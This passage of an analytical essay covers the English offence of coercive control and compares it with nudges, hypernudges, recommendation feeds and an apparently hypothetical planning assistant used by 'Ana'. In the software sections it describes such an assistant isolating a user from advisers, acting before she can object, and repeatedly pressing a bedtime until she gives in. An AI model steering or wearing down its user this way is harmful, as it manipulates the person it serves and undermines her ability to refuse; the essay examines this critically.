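Wiener thinks violence, or the fear of it, usually underpins control, but Stark and Hester cite estimates that physical violence plays little or no role in 25% to 30% of coercive control cases. They also describe a national survey in Finland in which older women whose partners had not assaulted them for an average of ten years reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners still assaulted them. Age might explain some of that difference, but the finding suggests that the harm can continue after the assaults stop.

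### The four elements of controlling behaviour

In September 2012 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, published a new definition of domestic abuse for government and public services. Stark drafted its wording on control and coercion, according to Wiener. Controlling behaviour was "a range of acts designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent" by four means:

- cutting them off from sources of support
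- exploiting their resources and abilities for the controller's own gain
- taking away what they need for independence, resistance and escape
- regulating their everyday behaviour.

The fourth element depends heavily on the other three. Simone can ignore a stranger who tells her to be in bed by ten. Andrew can make her obey the same instruction because he has her money and she has few people to turn to. The definition treated coercive behaviour separately, as assaults, threats, humiliation and other abuse used to harm, punish or frighten the victim.

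This definition guided services but had no legal force. Parliament created a criminal offence three years later without saying what "controlling or coercive" meant.

### What section 76 requires

The offence is in section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which took effect in December 2015 in England and Wales. It carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove four things:

- The person engaged in controlling or coercive behaviour repeatedly or continuously. Two occasions can be enough, and the acts need not be of the same kind, but two incidents ten years apart probably wouldn't count.
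- The two people were personally connected. This covers current and former spouses, civil partners, fiancés and intimate partners, as well as relatives and people who have been parents to the same child. Since April 2023 former partners need not live together.
- The behaviour had a serious effect. Either the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or they suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed their usual day-to-day activities.
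- The offender knew, or ought to have known, that it would have this effect. The test is what a reasonable person with the same information would know.

The last condition means that prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused wanted to dominate. A man who sees his wife give up her friends, her job and her evening class can't defend himself simply by saying he didn't realize she was unhappy.

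Proving a serious effect is harder when the victim has adapted. Someone who keeps every rule may have few frightening incidents to describe, and might sincerely deny being distressed. The CPS tells prosecutors that what looks like consent may be a way of coping. According to Stark and Hester, Scotland's 2018 law avoids some of this difficulty because the test is whether the offender could reasonably have understood that the behaviour would cause harm, and the victim does not have to prove that it did.

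Courts have also disagreed about whether violence is part of controlling behaviour. Wiener compares two Court of Appeal judgments from 2017. In one, the judges treated violence as part of the controlling behaviour, and in the other they said the offence was aimed at psychological abuse. The second judgment mentions several violent episodes that prosecutors never charged separately. Wiener attributes part of the confusion to official definitions. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021, for instance, lists controlling or coercive behaviour as one kind of abuse alongside physical, economic and emotional abuse, but Wiener sees such behaviour as the strategy that connects the other kinds.

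### When the controller means well

Subsections (8) to (10) of section 76 provide a defence for people who control someone in order to help. The defendant must have believed they were acting in the other person's best interests, and the behaviour must have been reasonable in all the circumstances. The defence isn't available for behaviour that made the other person fear violence.

The explanatory notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2015* give the example of someone caring for a mentally ill spouse who has to stay at home or take medication for their own protection. The carer's conduct might be controlling but still reasonable.

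A hypothetical couple, Martin and Joan, show how a case can meet one half of the test but not the other. Joan has just learned that she has type 2 diabetes. Martin plans her meals, keeps her bank card so that she can't buy sweets, rings every lunchtime to ask what she has eaten and tells her friends to stop inviting her to cafés. Her blood sugar improves, but she is so distressed that she has stopped going out.

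Martin passes the first half because he sincerely believes he is helping, but he would probably fail the second. Joan understands her illness and can decide what to eat, and he could have cooked her healthy dinners without taking her bank card. The Home Office guidance states that a genuine belief isn't enough if a reasonable person with the same information would find the behaviour unreasonable. It adds that people have a right to make decisions that others think unwise, and that making one doesn't show that they are unable to decide.

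If Joan instead had advanced dementia and couldn't remember whether she had eaten, it might be reasonable for Martin to lock up some of the food. Turning away her friends would be much harder to justify, because forgetting meals doesn't mean she can't enjoy a visit. The guidance draws on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which a person may be unable to make one decision, such as a complicated financial one, but able to make another. Carers are supposed to choose the option that least restricts the person's rights and freedom.

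If Martin had slammed his fist on the table whenever he found a chocolate wrapper, and Joan had feared that he would hit her, he could not have used the defence for that behaviour, even if the diet did her good.

Martin needs only enough evidence to raise the defence. Prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, which they can do by disproving either of its two parts. The guidance warns that abusers may present a victim as incapable, and suggests asking which professionals are involved in the person's care and, if there are none, why not.

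"Reasonable" is a vague standard, and two juries might disagree about Martin. Still, the test rightly separates a person's motives from their conduct, and under it good results don't excuse everything done to achieve them. Joan's blood sugar would help show whether the diet was sensible, but it wouldn't explain why Martin needed her bank card.

### How researchers measure control

There is no internationally agreed way to measure coercive control, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025). The ONS tested new questions in the official crime survey for England and Wales between 2017 and 2019, but dropped them because it could not be confident that they identified victims of the section 76 offence. Another set, covering both behaviour and its impact, became permanent in April 2025 after a two-year trial, but it still can't establish whether someone has been a victim of that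 offence.

The new survey questions also leave out some behaviour. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), they fully or partly match 48 of the 82 examples in the government's domestic abuse guidance, and abuse through technology is among the kinds they cover least. Women's Aid, a charity, objected when ONS published figures on behaviour without the answers about impact. Counting how often a partner asks where someone has been doesn't show whether the partner is curious or frightening.

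Researchers have meanwhile had to rely on older surveys. Myhill (2015), whose work Stark and Hester describe, counted respondents to the crime survey as victims of coercive control if a partner had both repeatedly belittled them until they felt worthless and frightened them with threats. Among respondents who had suffered some form of partner abuse, about 30% of the women met this standard, compared with 6% of the men. The measure leaves out anyone whose partner controls them without making threats.

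A broader measure may instead count the ordinary constraints of marriage as coercive control. In another study that Stark and Hester review, researchers gave 147 divorcing mothers a scale measuring dominance and isolation, then interviewed them. The most common pattern was "constraint through commitment", in which one or both partners limited themselves or each other to keep the marriage going and raise children in the conventional way. A minority of situations involved "constraint through force", in which husbands used the same conventions to take away their wives' freedom. The same behavior, such as a mother never going out on Thursdays, could fit either pattern.

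### What control predicts, and what happens after leaving

The level of control in a relationship appears to predict later danger better than past violence does. The main evidence comes from 965 couples in Arizona whom courts had ordered to attend mediation. They had been separated for six months on average. A quarter of the women reported coercive control "a lot" or "all the time", while 10% reported moderate or high physical abuse.

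Some of the women reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separation. Of these women, 80% had experienced moderate to high control during the marriage but little or no physical violence. Someone who looked only for earlier violence would therefore have missed most of the women in the greatest danger, though this doesn't mean that 80% of controlled women were later attacked. The exact figure may not apply elsewhere, because all these couples were in court-ordered mediation and women who had suffered violence after leaving might have remembered the marriage as more controlling.

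Leaving often fails to end the abuse. Stark and Hester quote a 2017 study by Sharp-Jeffs, Kelly and Klein in which over 90% of the women suffered abuse after separation. Their freedom to act grew when they left or entered a refuge, then shrank again while the men remained at large. Because these women had all left abusive men, we can infer little from the figure about separations in general. But it is a serious problem for any theory that treats the ability to leave as sufficient protection.

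A former partner may still share children with the victim, know where she works or have her passwords. The Home Office guidance describes abusers who send unnecessary legal letters or fail to turn up to court. Separation can also be very dangerous. In a review of domestic homicides and victim suicides from April 2021 to March 2022, the relationship had recently ended, or seemed likely to end, in 19% of the cases involving intimate partners. A woman who stays may therefore have judged her safety accurately.

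### How common abuse is and how often courts convict

About 4.7 million people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, or 9.6%, experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2026, according to ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026). The figure was 3.8 million a year earlier. ONS thinks some of the increase is real, although changes to the questionnaire may have affected its size. In the same year, 73.1% of the 61,104 prosecutions for crimes related to domestic abuse ended in conviction.

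Those figures cover every kind of domestic abuse. For coercive control alone, police recorded 49,557 offences in the year to March 2025 (ONS, *Domestic abuse prevalence and trends*, 2025). The CPS counted 198 charges in 2016, 4,955 in 2024 and 3,149 in the first half of 2025. The police and CPS figures cover different periods, but they suggest roughly one charge for every ten recorded offences. Better recognition by police may explain much of the rise in charges, so the rise doesn't show that coercive control is becoming more common.

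Convictions are rarer still. Around 6% of the offences police recorded in the year to March 2023 led to a charge, and courts convicted between 52% and 60% of those charged, according to Wells Nub News' *Coercive control charges rise in Somerset but convictions remain rare*. These rates imply three or four convictions for every hundred recorded offences. Northern Ireland has its own domestic abuse offence, and its statistics agency, NISRA, reported 211 convictions in 438 court cases in 2024-25.

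Men made up 98% of the people the CPS prosecuted for coercive control in the year to March 2022, counting only cases where prosecutors recorded the defendant's sex. Stark argued that men's control of women draws on wider inequality, for example when a husband polices the cooking and cleaning that people already expect wives to do. Coercive control also occurs in same-sex relationships, as Hester and a colleague found in a British survey of 746 LGBT people.

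### The case against making control a crime

Some researchers who accept that coercive control is real and harmful still think section 76 was a mistake. Walby and Towers, who study violence through crime surveys, worry that police will lose interest in assaults if they have to look for patterns. They also want surveys to keep counting each assault. With a colleague, they had shown that capping official figures at six crimes per victim hid a rise in violence against women. Recording forty assaults as one case of coercive control would again leave most of the violence out of the figures.

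Stark and Hester reply that injuries are a poor guide to who controls whom, since women defending themselves with weapons inflict some of the worst. Repeated minor assaults can also do more damage than a single serious one. Both sides have a point, and a survey could count assaults and also ask about the pattern of control. As for policing, Stark reviewed 18 early prosecutions and concluded that courts were applying the law correctly to long histories of abuse, often including violence. But such a review can't show what happened to the thousands of reports that never reached court.

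Sandra Walklate and Kate Fitz-Gibbon make a broader objection in *The Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (2019), where they conclude that the offence fails the people it is supposed to protect. In *Why Criminalise Coercive Control?* (2021), they contrast 308 convictions in 2018 with an estimated 2.4 million people who experienced domestic abuse in a year. They add that more frequent use of a law doesn't prove that it makes anyone safer. Some women may even be worse off after calling the police, especially women from ethnic minorities, Indigenous women in Australia and women with disabilities, who may face more state control over themselves and their children. Police sometimes arrest the victim along with the abuser.

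Supporters say the offence puts individual assaults in context and teaches people to recognise abuse. Maggie's account fits this argument, since she hadn't known that what was happening to her could be a crime. Charges have grown twenty-five-fold since 2016, which weakens the complaint that prosecutors barely use the law. Critics also say nobody has shown that it makes women safer, and that objection has not weakened.

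The state could also end up controlling an abused woman in her partner's place. Barlow and Walklate (2022), in *Criminalising Coercive Control*, quote a legal scholar's warning about courts that assume an abused woman can't make her own decisions. If she wants to stay because she loves her partner, and a judge overrules her in the belief that she is under his control, someone else is again deciding for her. Barlow and Walklate note that women living with violence have historically asked for changes to divorce, custody and property law. Such changes make leaving easier, and they don't require a court to decide whether a woman's choices are her own. But they can't do much about a man who follows her to her new address, so some victims will also need the criminal law.

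### What carries over to software

Ana chose to use her assistant, isn't afraid of it, and could delete it this evening without fear of being stalked. It isn't jealous of her friends and has no history of violence. Section 76 would not apply to the company behind it, however badly the company behaved, because the company is not her partner, former partner or relative. The section also would not apply to an AI companion that pleads with a user to stay. However, the offence could cover a husband who used Ana's assistant to control her.

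One could object that any comparison belittles abuse. A woman who has eaten from a dog bowl on her partner's orders might reasonably resent being compared with someone whose phone buys too much food. Using the term loosely could also do practical harm if police and jurors came to associate coercive control with irritating apps. Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon already worry about "coercive control creep" within the law, and extending the label to every persistent bedtime reminder would be much worse.

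This is a good reason not to call Ana a victim or the company an abuser, but a weaker reason to ignore abuse research on how people lose the ability to refuse. The four elements of the Home Office definition are specific enough that one can compare particular means of control without claiming that the harm is similar.

| Element | In an abusive relationship | What to look for in a planning assistant |
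|---|---|---|
| Isolation from support | A partner blocks her friends' numbers | It filters or answers messages from people who might advise her against it |
| Exploitation of resources | He takes her wages | The company steers her spending for its own profit |
| Loss of the means to resist or leave | He takes her wheelchair to work | It acts before she can object, or holds the only copy of her records |
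| Regulation of everyday behaviour | He dictates her meals and punishes lapses | It sets her meals and bedtime, and she loses money if she ignores them |

The definition covers acts "designed" to make someone subordinate or dependent, but a company might produce dependence without intending it. Section 76's standard of what someone ought to know is more useful here. A company that can see thousands of users try to cancel and give up has good reason to know that leaving is hard, whatever its designers intended.

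The best-interests defence can also help us judge cases outside court, such as Ana's. The company may sincerely believe that she needs more sleep, and may be right, but it would still have to explain why a gentler method wouldn't work and why her poor judgment about bedtimes entitles it to manage her friendships. Using rewards instead of punishments does little to excuse the company, since controlling partners give presents too.

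Fear is the feature of coercive control that carries over least well to helpful optimization. In Wiener's interviews, victims find the daily rules hard to resist largely because they fear what will happen if they break them. Without that fear, regulating someone's everyday behaviour is weak evidence of coercive control by itself. Ana asked for help with her meals and sleep, and a strict personal trainer might regulate both. Losing the means to resist or leave is much stronger evidence. One can check for it without guessing at anyone's motives, by asking whether Ana can stop an action before it takes effect and take her records with her if she leaves.

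## Nudges and recommendation systems: when an opt-out is enough

Nudges are meant to be easy to avoid, and most software that steers people also offers some way to opt out. A user can scroll past the top item in a feed, untick a box or ignore a suggested bedtime. Whether an opt-out is enough depends on how easy it is to use and whether the software keeps prompting people after they decline.

### The case for steering people

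The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein defend libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions may steer people towards their own good as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they imagine a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. The food has to go in some order, so the director could pick the one that seems best for the customers, pick one at random, or pick the one that would make customers as fat as possible. Hardly anyone would defend the last two.

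Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that a cafeteria director often can't avoid paternalism by giving customers whatever they would have chosen on their own. If people take more of whatever comes first, they may have no settled preference between apples and cake for the director to follow. Forcing people to choose doesn't avoid paternalism either. An employer could make all new staff tick yes or no to a pension, but many of them would prefer not to have to decide, so the employer would be overriding their wishes for their own good.

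Thaler and Sunstein also argue that people make predictable mistakes. In one study, employees who had picked their own retirement investments saw the likely income from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, their colleagues' average and their colleagues' median. Only 20% preferred their own to the median. Patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10% are dead, and the wording affects doctors too.

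Starting points affect choices as much as wording does. In another experiment, law students would typically give up $6,000 of salary for two extra weeks of holiday. When the law gave them those weeks from the start, they typically wanted $13,000 to give them up. Neither figure is clearly the students' real preference.

This shows that some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't justify any particular amount. A cafeteria has to put the cake somewhere, but its staff don't have to press fruit on diners who have already sat down. It also doesn't follow that whoever arranges the options will do so for the benefit of the people choosing. Sunstein and Thaler accept that planners can be confused or have bad motives, but they reply that people can reject the plan, so their argument relies heavily on the opt-out.

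### What "easy and cheap to avoid" means

Sunstein and Thaler treat the burden of choosing otherwise as a matter of degree, so there is no obvious point at which steering turns into compulsion. Walking past the fruit to reach the cake barely inconveniences a diner, and fetching the cake from another room is slightly more trouble. A cooling-off period makes a buyer wait a few days. Even a seat-belt law leaves a determined driver free to pay the fine, and the law becomes more like a nudge as the expected fine falls towards zero.

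How easy it is to opt out depends on more than money and clicks. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, notes that Thaler and Sunstein admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided", and offers one based on what a person can resist. He counts an influence as easy to resist if someone who doesn't want to go along with it can oppose it with little effort. The person must be able to become aware of the pressure and stop the urge it triggers. The circumstances also mustn't seriously weaken either ability, as time pressure, stress, tiredness, distraction and deference to authority tend to do.

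Saghai uses the term "behavioural prod" for an influence that leaves every option open but is hard to resist. One example is a television advertisement for a medicine in which a voice lists the side effects in a monotone while butterflies and happy people fill the screen. Viewers can refuse the medicine without penalty, but the pictures draw their attention away from the best reason to refuse it. In another example, a researcher gave people a false memory of having loved asparagus as children, after which they were willing to pay more for it. They could still decline the asparagus, but they had little reason to question a taste they believed they had always had.

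Ana can dismiss her assistant's 10:30 bedtime with one tap at any time. At four in the afternoon she can think about whether she wants it, but at ten at night, after a bad day, she may agree just to make the message go away. If the assistant learns when she is most likely to accept, it may in effect be learning when she finds it hardest to refuse.

For public policy, Saghai judges how easy a nudge is to resist by what one can expect of the average person in the group. That standard is reasonable for a poster, which everyone sees in the same form, but poor for software that adjusts to one person, since the company may have the data to tell that this user is exhausted tonight. Saghai's definition also doesn't apply to people who have no preference yet, because they have no basis for resisting. If Ana has never thought about when to go to bed, the assistant may be giving her a preference, so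 we learn little from her not objecting.

### Resisting a nudge without noticing it

De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a person can resist a nudge without being aware of it. They imagine a chief executive who secretly tells the company cafeteria to put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body. He looks for something healthier and buys it, with no idea that anyone arranged the shelves to tempt him. According to De Marco and Douglas, he has easily resisted the nudge.

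The example of Liliana is meant to address the objection that Jacob had nothing to resist because he wasn't tempted. Liliana is on a diet and does feel tempted, but she leaves the chocolate pudding behind by reminding herself why she started the diet or by picturing the pudding as mud. She knows no more about Giovanni's scheme than Jacob does.

Transparency can even make a nudge harder to resist. If an employer explains that it enrols staff in a pension to increase their savings, staff may take the explanation as expert advice and become less willing to opt out. De Marco and Douglas think there may still be other reasons to disclose a nudge, such as allowing people to hold the nudger to account.

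De Marco and Douglas's examples are convincing, but Jacob and Liliana both know what they want before they reach the counter, and both can see that there is other food. De Marco and Douglas distinguish between knowing that the pudding is at eye level, that its position affects people, and that someone put it there for that reason. They argue that people can do without the last two kinds of knowledge. A person still has to know that there is a choice to make. Ana can't decide against sending her regrets to a friend if she never saw the draft, however firm her views about friendship. De Marco and Douglas also limit their argument to a single nudge aimed at one person, so it doesn't cover the effects of repeated nudges.

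### How strong nudges are

In 2022, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined 447 results from nudge experiments in 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). If outcomes follow a bell curve, the typical nudged person would score higher than about 67% of people who were not nudged, compared with 50% if nudges did nothing.

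But experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't, so the published average is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues reported moderate bias of this kind. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) argued in a letter to the journal that this bias should have been the main finding. After correcting the same data for it, they found no remaining evidence that nudges work.

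This meta-analysis doesn't show that every nudge is useless, because an average near zero could also mean that a few work very well and most don't. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, used it as a typical example of the problem with averaging studies of very different things. A pension default and a poster about taking the stairs are both called nudges but have little else in common.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos dealt with missing studies in another way for *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by obtaining all the trials, published or not, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge increased the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, or 8% of the rate without the nudge. In a comparison group of trials from academic journals, the increase was 8.7 points,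 or 33%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by the small size of many academic trials.

Typical government nudges, often things like reworded letters, change what 1.4% of people do. That is reassuring for anyone who worries that nudges overpower people. But a company that achieved the same effect among ten million users would change what 140,000 of them did, so a nudge can be well worth sending even if nearly everyone ignores it.

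### What a sticky default shows

Defaults are the main exception to these modest results, and the government trials hardly used them. In a case that Thaler and Sunstein cite, a company began enrolling new staff in its retirement plan unless they opted out, instead of asking them to sign up. Initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%.

If the two groups of staff were otherwise alike, 49 in every 100 would have joined anyway and 14 refused even when joining was automatic. The other 37 ended up wherever the default put them. It is tempting to say that these 37 couldn't refuse, or else that they were happy to join, but the figures don't show either. Sunstein and Thaler give several reasons why people stick with a default:

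- They take it as a hint about what sensible people do.
- They put off filling in the form, or lose it.
- They value something more once they have it.
- They had no clear preference in the first place.

The people counted as enrolled include those who took the default as good advice, which is a decision of sorts, and those who lost the form and never decided. Sunstein and Thaler see the low number of opt-outs as evidence, though not proof, that automatic enrolment helps people. Even a helpful default can reduce some people's savings. Plans often started everyone at 3% of pay, and some employees would have saved more if they had chosen their own rate.

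To find out whether people could refuse, we need to know how many tried. Suppose 14 in every 100 employees tried to opt out and all of them managed it in two minutes. The other 86 probably could have too. Now suppose 30 tried, but 16 of them gave up after failing to find the form. Enrolment is 86% in both cases, but in the second, more than half of those who wanted to leave could not. The company can usually count these failed attempts, but an outsider can't work them out from the enrolment rate alone.

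The opt-out also matters more to some people than to others. If Rosa's employer enrolled her at 3% of the $2,200 she had before any rewards, she would lose $66 of the $100 she has left each month, and a lost opt-out form could leave her unable to pay a bill.

Save More Tomorrow, a plan that Thaler designed with the economist Shlomo Benartzi, enrolls only employees who choose to join. They agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into savings, and they stay in the plan until they opt out or reach a limit. At the first company to try it, those who joined raised their savings from 3.5% to 11.6% of their pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Inertia may have kept them in the plan, but they had chosen to join it.

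### Nudges that follow people

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for steering that adapts to a person's responses. The software observes what the person does, predicts what they are likely to accept, rearranges their options accordingly, and learns from the response. This cycle may repeat within seconds. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

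Personalisation alone doesn't make a nudge a hypernudge. In one American programme, students applying for financial aid received different text messages depending on how much of the form they had completed. Mills doesn't count this as a hypernudge, because the messages went out on a fixed schedule and changed only when a student made progress. A satellite navigation app is different because it reacts to every turn and to the traffic.

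Mills compares the app with a speed hump. A driver who takes the hump fast is uncomfortable for a moment, but "the hump does not chase the driver down the road". A driver who ignores the app's instruction to turn left keeps getting new ones. Most drivers are glad of this because they chose the destination. Persistence becomes a problem when someone else chose the goal, as when a ride-hailing company prompts its drivers to keep working.

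Each of these prompts can be easy to refuse while the whole series is not. Suppose that Ana wants to decide each night when to go to bed, and that every evening her assistant finds a new way of asking her to make 10:30 permanent. On any one evening, the chance that she refuses is 95%. If the evenings are independent, the chance that she refuses every time is:

chance of refusing *n* times in a row = 0.95ⁿ

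If an assistant repeats a suggestion every evening and a user has a 95% chance of refusing each time, the chance that she refuses 20 evenings in a row is about 36%, so she has probably agreed by then. If the assistant learns which wording works and her chance of refusing each time falls to 90%, the chance of 20 refusals in a row falls to about 12%.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because Ana might become annoyed and refuse more firmly, or get tired of refusing. But the calculation shows why the rule for ending the conversation matters so much, since her yes lasts indefinitely while her no lasts only one day. If the assistant treated a no as settled for six months, she would have to refuse only once, and her chance of keeping her evenings to herself would return to 95%. The company could make this change without weakening any prompt or making it easier to dismiss.

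Refusing also takes time. Forty prompts a day at five seconds each would take up about 20 hours of Ana's year. Mills calls this the burden of avoidance and adds a burden of understanding. People can learn that shops put sweets by the till, but a system that treats every user differently and changes every week is much harder to understand. Users also bear a burden of experimentation, because finding out what works requires trying things on them.

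Mills cites the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing's view that people can't opt out of a hypernudge without quitting the service. That is often true today, and quitting may be difficult too. But designers choose whether to offer a separate opt-out. A map app could show the route and stay silent after a wrong turn, and Ana's assistant could keep her calendar without commenting on her bedtime.

### Sunstein's choice engines

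Sunstein thinks personalised software could be better than ordinary nudges, because they treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people they are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar weakness, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them.

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) proposes "choice engines", which ask people what they need and then make a recommendation. For example, a person might want a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. The engine could also correct common mistakes. One study found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A choice engine could add up the running costs and label one car "Best For You", while still letting the buyer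 look at the rest.

Sunstein distinguishes several degrees of paternalism. A recommendation engine for retirement savings might only list suitable plans. A moderately paternalistic one might add extra clicks and "are you sure?" messages before users can choose a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might forbid every plan except the one it recommends, which is coercive paternalism and no longer a nudge.

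The moderate version needs the most scrutiny because a company would use the same extra clicks and repeated questions to stop people from cancelling. Sunstein calls these "light patterns" when they help the consumer and "dark patterns" when they do harm. But a user who runs into an unexpected extra click usually can't tell which kind it is, and the company may sincerely believe that leaving would be a mistake.

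In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) repeats the case for choice engines and argues that they can improve people's lives and respect their autonomy and dignity. He also warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines are dangerous even when nobody abuses them, and that an opt-out can't keep them libertarian. It draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that judgement, like a muscle, grows through use. Someone who accepts excellent recommendations for ten years may still have every option but no longer be able to assess them. They can always opt out, but have little basis for deciding when to.

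Mill's argument seems too pessimistic when applied to buying a refrigerator. People have long asked better-informed friends what to buy, and the effort they save can go into choices they care about more. His argument is stronger for decisions such as whom to see and what work to do, where much of the value is in working out what one wants.

The reply's other objection is harder to answer. Sunstein wants engines to recommend what people would choose if they were well informed and free from bias, so someone has to decide what counts as a bias. If Ana stays up late reading novels, this could be poor self-control or just how she likes to spend her evenings. An engine that treats it as a mistake will steer her towards going to bed earlier. After a few years she may well prefer that, and nobody will be able to tell whether she had this preference all along or the engine created it.

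Sunstein's partial answer is to let users tell the engine what they care about and choose how much it explains. If Ana could tell hers that late nights are not an error, she could opt out of the engine's goal as well as each recommendation, which would help her more than a button that dismisses tonight's message.

### How a feed decides what to show

Feeds are the most familiar hypernudges. Around 2014, Facebook chose roughly 300 posts a day for a typical user from about 1,500 candidates, according to figures Mills reports. A recommendation system of this kind gathers candidates and predicts how the person will respond to each one, such as by clicking, commenting or continuing to watch. It then combines these predictions into a score for each candidate and ranks the candidates by score.

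In the simplified version that Mills gives, the score is a weighted sum:

score = *Ax* + *By* + *Cz*

Here *x*, *y* and *z* are measurements, such as how recent a post is and how many people like it. *A*, *B* and *C* are their weights, which add up to 100%. Whoever sets the weights decides which qualities move a post up the feed.

A still simpler feed might rank items only by the predicted time a person will spend on them. Suppose it has three candidates for Ana late one evening. The last column shows how likely she is to say the next morning that she was glad to have seen the item. All the numbers are invented.

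| Item | Chance of a click | Minutes if she clicks | Expected minutes (the score) | Chance she is glad next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passengers fight over an aeroplane seat | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| A first cello lesson | 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 70% |
| An old friend is moving back to town | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 90% |

The system ranks the fight first and correctly predicts that Ana is more likely to click on it than on either of the other items. But she would most endorse the news about her friend, which the system ranks last, partly because it takes only a minute to read.

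A company could ask users what they were glad to have seen, predict their answers and add those predictions to the score. If the score were the expected minutes plus three times the chance that Ana is glad, the friend would score 2.9, the cello lesson 2.7 and the fight 1.5, which would reverse the order. Users' answers aren't perfect either, since people may claim to want more cello lessons than they would watch. A company that earns money from advertising also has a reason to give these predictions little weight.

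Ana can easily avoid this nudge by scrolling past the fight. But if she watches it, the system records four minutes of interest, and tomorrow's feed may contain more fights. Her regret the next morning won't affect the feed unless the company gives her a way to express it and then acts on what she says. In practice, the feed may reflect what she watches in her weakest moments far more than what she thinks of it later.

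Some researchers would let users set the weights themselves, for example making recency count for 25% of the score. Mills points out that this is harder than it sounds. It isn't obvious how to measure whether one post is similar to another, and a Facebook engineering manager said in 2013 that the feed used up to 100,000 variables. If users can adjust five of them, the company still controls the rest. A switch that turns off personal ranking is cruder, but people can tell what it does.

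### When leaving alone costs more than leaving together

An opt-out can also fail when every user can leave in a minute and nobody has designed anything to stop them. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues studied this in experiments with American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked how much money students would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to give it up together. The answers could affect what happened, so students had a reason to be honest.

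| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

By a standard economic measure, the first row means that TikTok is worth $59 to its users. The second row suggests that many of them would be better off without it. Both can be true because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes, the news and possibly the party. If everyone leaves, there is much less to miss. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would prefer a world without the platform.

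The participants were students, whose social lives may depend on the two apps more than most people's. Four weeks is also too short for a group of friends to settle on another way of keeping in touch. Still, the result shows that continued use can be poor evidence that people are glad a product exists, even when they sincerely demand money to stop using it.

In Brian Barry's terms, the loss from leaving a platform is mostly associative, since it comes from other people using their freedom to stay and not from any threat by the platform. An easier way to delete an account wouldn't reduce this loss much. Letting users leave as a group, or keep in touch with people on the platform after leaving, might help.

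### The right to a feed without profiling

European law lets users of the largest platforms refuse personal ranking and keep using the service. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict what someone will like or do. Such a version might show the newest posts first. Platforms that offer several versions must also let people switch between them at any time, in a place that is easy to find.

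Meta offered Facebook and Instagram users feeds that weren't based on profiling, but users had to look for them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took the company to court because users who chose one were back in the profiled feed after they closed the app or moved to another part of it.

On 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom in urgent proceedings. It held that an option that keeps resetting itself conflicts with the Act's aim of giving users real control. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the alternative easy to reach and to remember each user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it failed to comply. The order covered users in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal.

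The dispute matters even though switching feeds took only a few taps, because someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to switch each time. If they forgot even once, Instagram could use the profiled feed to learn more about what holds their attention. Under the court's order, they have to refuse that feed only once.

The right has limits. It doesn't help the student who would miss the party, because everyone else is still on the platform. A feed that shows the newest posts first also rewards whoever posts most often. Some users will find it dull and switch back, as they are entitled to do.

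A planning assistant that didn't profile Ana would be nearly useless to her, since she wants a plan that takes account of her diet, her job and her friends. The duty to remember a refusal would be much easier to apply to the assistant. If she tells it to stop suggesting bedtimes, it can record the instruction and follow it until she changes her mind, while still ordering the lentils.

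## Gig work and workplace wellness programmes: when refusing costs income

A driver who turns down a trip loses money, whereas someone who turns off a personalised feed may only be less entertained. Companies such as Uber and DoorDash rely on software to assign, monitor, pay, rate and remove workers, a practice called algorithmic management. Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, worked part-time as an Uber driver for three years and told Knowledge at Wharton that she never spoke to an Uber employee in that time.

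In the United States, gig companies generally treat drivers and couriers as independent contractors, who can in theory refuse work. How much a refusal costs them depends partly on when in the shift they refuse.

### Offers and acceptance rates

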